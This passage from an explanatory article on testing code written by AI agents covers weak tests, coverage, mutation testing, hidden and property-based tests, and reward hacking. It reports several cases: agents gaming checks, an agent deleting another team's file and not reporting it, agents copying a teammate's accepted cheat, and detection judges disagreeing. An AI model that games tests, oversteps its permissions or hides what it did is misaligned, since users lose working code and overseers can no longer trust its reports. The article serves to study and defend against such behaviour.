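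Agreement also can't expose a misreading that most of the programs and tests share. If two of the three programs had returned `x * (x + 1)`, the wrong test would have scored higher than the correct tests for 3 and 4. In Mehta's experiment, GPT-5's repeated attempts agreed on a mistake. Having a different model write the tests may help, and in the GPT-4 runs the small model Qwen3-4B wrote them. But when Qwen3-4B wrote both the programs and the tests, its HumanEval score still rose from 76.2% to 92.1%, about as much as GPT-4's.

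### Tests that check too little

A test can be correct and still accept a wrong program. To measure how often this happened in ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues ran their generated tests on a trivially wrong program, which passed an average of 18.5% of them. One weak test requested a program's help text but checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Another checked only that the output contained an asterisk.

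The researchers then wrote 21 rules for spotting weak tests. One flags a test that accepts either of two results, and another flags a test that searches the output for a string shorter than 15 characters. An agent revised the flagged tests, and the trivially wrong program then passed only 3.7% of the tests. The researchers deleted the tests it still passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, though their ranking didn't change.

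A common measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Here is a correct version of the car park function with two tests:

```python
def parking_fee(minutes):
    fee = 3 * math.ceil(minutes / 60)
    if fee > 20:
        fee = 20
    return fee

def test_short_stay():
    assert parking_fee(80) == 6

def test_maximum():
    assert parking_fee(600) == 20
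```

`math.ceil` rounds up. The first test runs three of the four lines inside the function, so its coverage is 75%. The second test also runs `fee = 20`, which brings coverage to 100%. If the first line divided by 61 instead of 60, both tests would still pass with 100% coverage, but a stay of 121 minutes would cost $6 instead of $9.

Full coverage therefore doesn't prove that a program is correct. A line can run without any test checking its result, or it can give the right result for the tested inputs and a wrong one for others. Coverage also doesn't count missing lines, so if the agent had left out the $20 maximum, the first test alone would have reached 100%.

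Mutation testing checks whether the tests can detect mistakes. A tool makes one small change to the program, runs the tests, restores the program and tries another change. The mutation score is the share of changes that make at least one test fail:

| Change to the program | Fee for 80 minutes | Fee for 600 minutes | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 4 per hour instead of 3 | 8 | 20 | yes |
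| Round down instead of up | 3 | 20 | yes |
| Set the maximum fee to 21 in the fourth line | 6 | 21 | yes |
| Divide by 61 instead of 60 | 6 | 20 | no |
| Replace `>` with `>=` | 6 | 20 | no |

The tests detect three of the five changes, a mutation score of 60%. A test that 121 minutes cost $9 would detect the fourth. No test can detect the last change, because a fee of exactly $20 stays at $20 with or without it. Someone may have to examine such cases by hand. Mutation testing is also slow. If a tool makes 1,000 changes and the test suite takes a minute, running every test for every change takes almost 17 hours.

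How well these measures predict bug detection also depends on the code the tests were written from. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from correct code, coverage was moderately and sometimes strongly related to how many bugs the tests could detect, but the relationship was weak when they wrote tests from buggy code. An agent that tests its own new code doesn't know whether that code is correct, so high coverage is weak evidence that its tests would expose a bug.

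### Behaviour that nobody tests

Mutation testing only changes existing code, so it can't reveal a requirement missing from both the program and the tests. A feature list helps because someone can check which test would fail if each feature were missing. But the list may also omit requirements. The car park's owner might ask for the correct fee without mentioning that one driver shouldn't be able to see another driver's payments.

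Performance is easy to overlook for the same reason. ProgramBench's tests don't measure speed or memory use, so they wouldn't detect a slowdown like the one in the SQLite version built with Carlini's C compiler.

### Passing the test without doing the task

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The program that charges $6 for every stay is a simple example. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for results that pass a check. If the check has a loophole, training can reward the model for using it. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that AI developers have encountered this in coding tasks.

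The rates vary enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The figures are averages over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
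| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and several kinds of cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model games the tests in a coding project. They are also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

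An agent's situation also affects how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Projects in which many agents share files and a history, like those at Anthropic and Cursor, may therefore need to hide rejected work from other agents.

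Such behaviour is hard to detect afterwards in unclear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on programming problems: hidden tests, a model that judged the agent's work, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and hidden tests added little. But when Yang and colleagues gave agents internet access in ProgramBench, their nine judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models. One agent had read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't.

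### Safeguards and what they cost

The most direct way to catch a wrong test is to ask someone who knows the correct answer. The car park's owner doesn't need to read Python to see that 80 minutes should cost $6, so an agent can list its examples in plain words and ask the owner to confirm them. This takes time, and the owner may approve a long list without reading it. A written specification reduces this checking but doesn't eliminate it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models' tests detected more faults when the expected results came from a specification, but people still had to check those results.

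People don't necessarily have to write the tests themselves. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests that a model wrote with extra context detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison probably favours the model, because bugs that reach a real project have often already got past its tests. Still, the result suggests that a model can add useful tests to a project's existing ones.

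A separate agent can write the tests from the requirements without seeing the code, so the code can't mislead it in the way Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found. This takes extra model calls, and if both agents use the same model, the test writer may misread the requirements just as the coding agent does. Asking both agents to list anything ambiguous before they start could reveal such a misreading, but only if at least one of them identifies the ambiguity.

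Making the test files read-only prevents the coding agent from weakening or deleting a test, but it also prevents the agent from correcting a wrong one. The agent must then either leave that test failing or change correct code to pass it. In the experiments with TDD-Agent, all three models did better when they could revise the tests as well as the code. A compromise is to let the agent report a test it thinks is wrong and have a person or another agent decide.

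A hidden test for a 200-minute stay, which should cost $12, would expose the program that always charges $6. But a hidden test loses much of its value once the agent receives a detailed report of how it failed the test, because the agent can then write code for that case. In StaminaBench, detailed reports helped agents most, so a project may need two sets of tests, one for feedback and another for a final check, and someone has to write and maintain both.

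End-to-end checks run the program as a user would. In the car park, a tester would take a ticket, wait or change the clock, pay the displayed fee and see whether the barrier opens. This could reveal that the payment machine never calls the corrected `parking_fee`, a problem that a unit test of `parking_fee` can't show. But these checks are slow, break when the screen layout changes, and often show only that something failed between the ticket and the barrier.

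Property-based tests check a general rule on many generated inputs. At $3 an hour, a driver should always pay at least five cents a minute until the fee reaches $20:

```python
def test_minimum_price():
    for _ in range(100):
        minutes = random.randint(1, 600)
        assert parking_fee(minutes) >= min(20, minutes / 20)
```

The version that divides by 61 breaks this rule for 21 of the 600 possible stays, including 61 and 121 minutes. Each random input has a 3.5% chance of exposing the mistake, and 100 inputs have about a 97% chance ($1 - 0.965^{100}$). The programmer doesn't have to guess which stays will reveal it. But a function that charges $20 for every stay also satisfies the rule, so the suite still needs some exact examples. Because the inputs are random, a faulty program can pass one run and fail the next. When a run fails, the programmer should save the failing input as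 an ordinary test.
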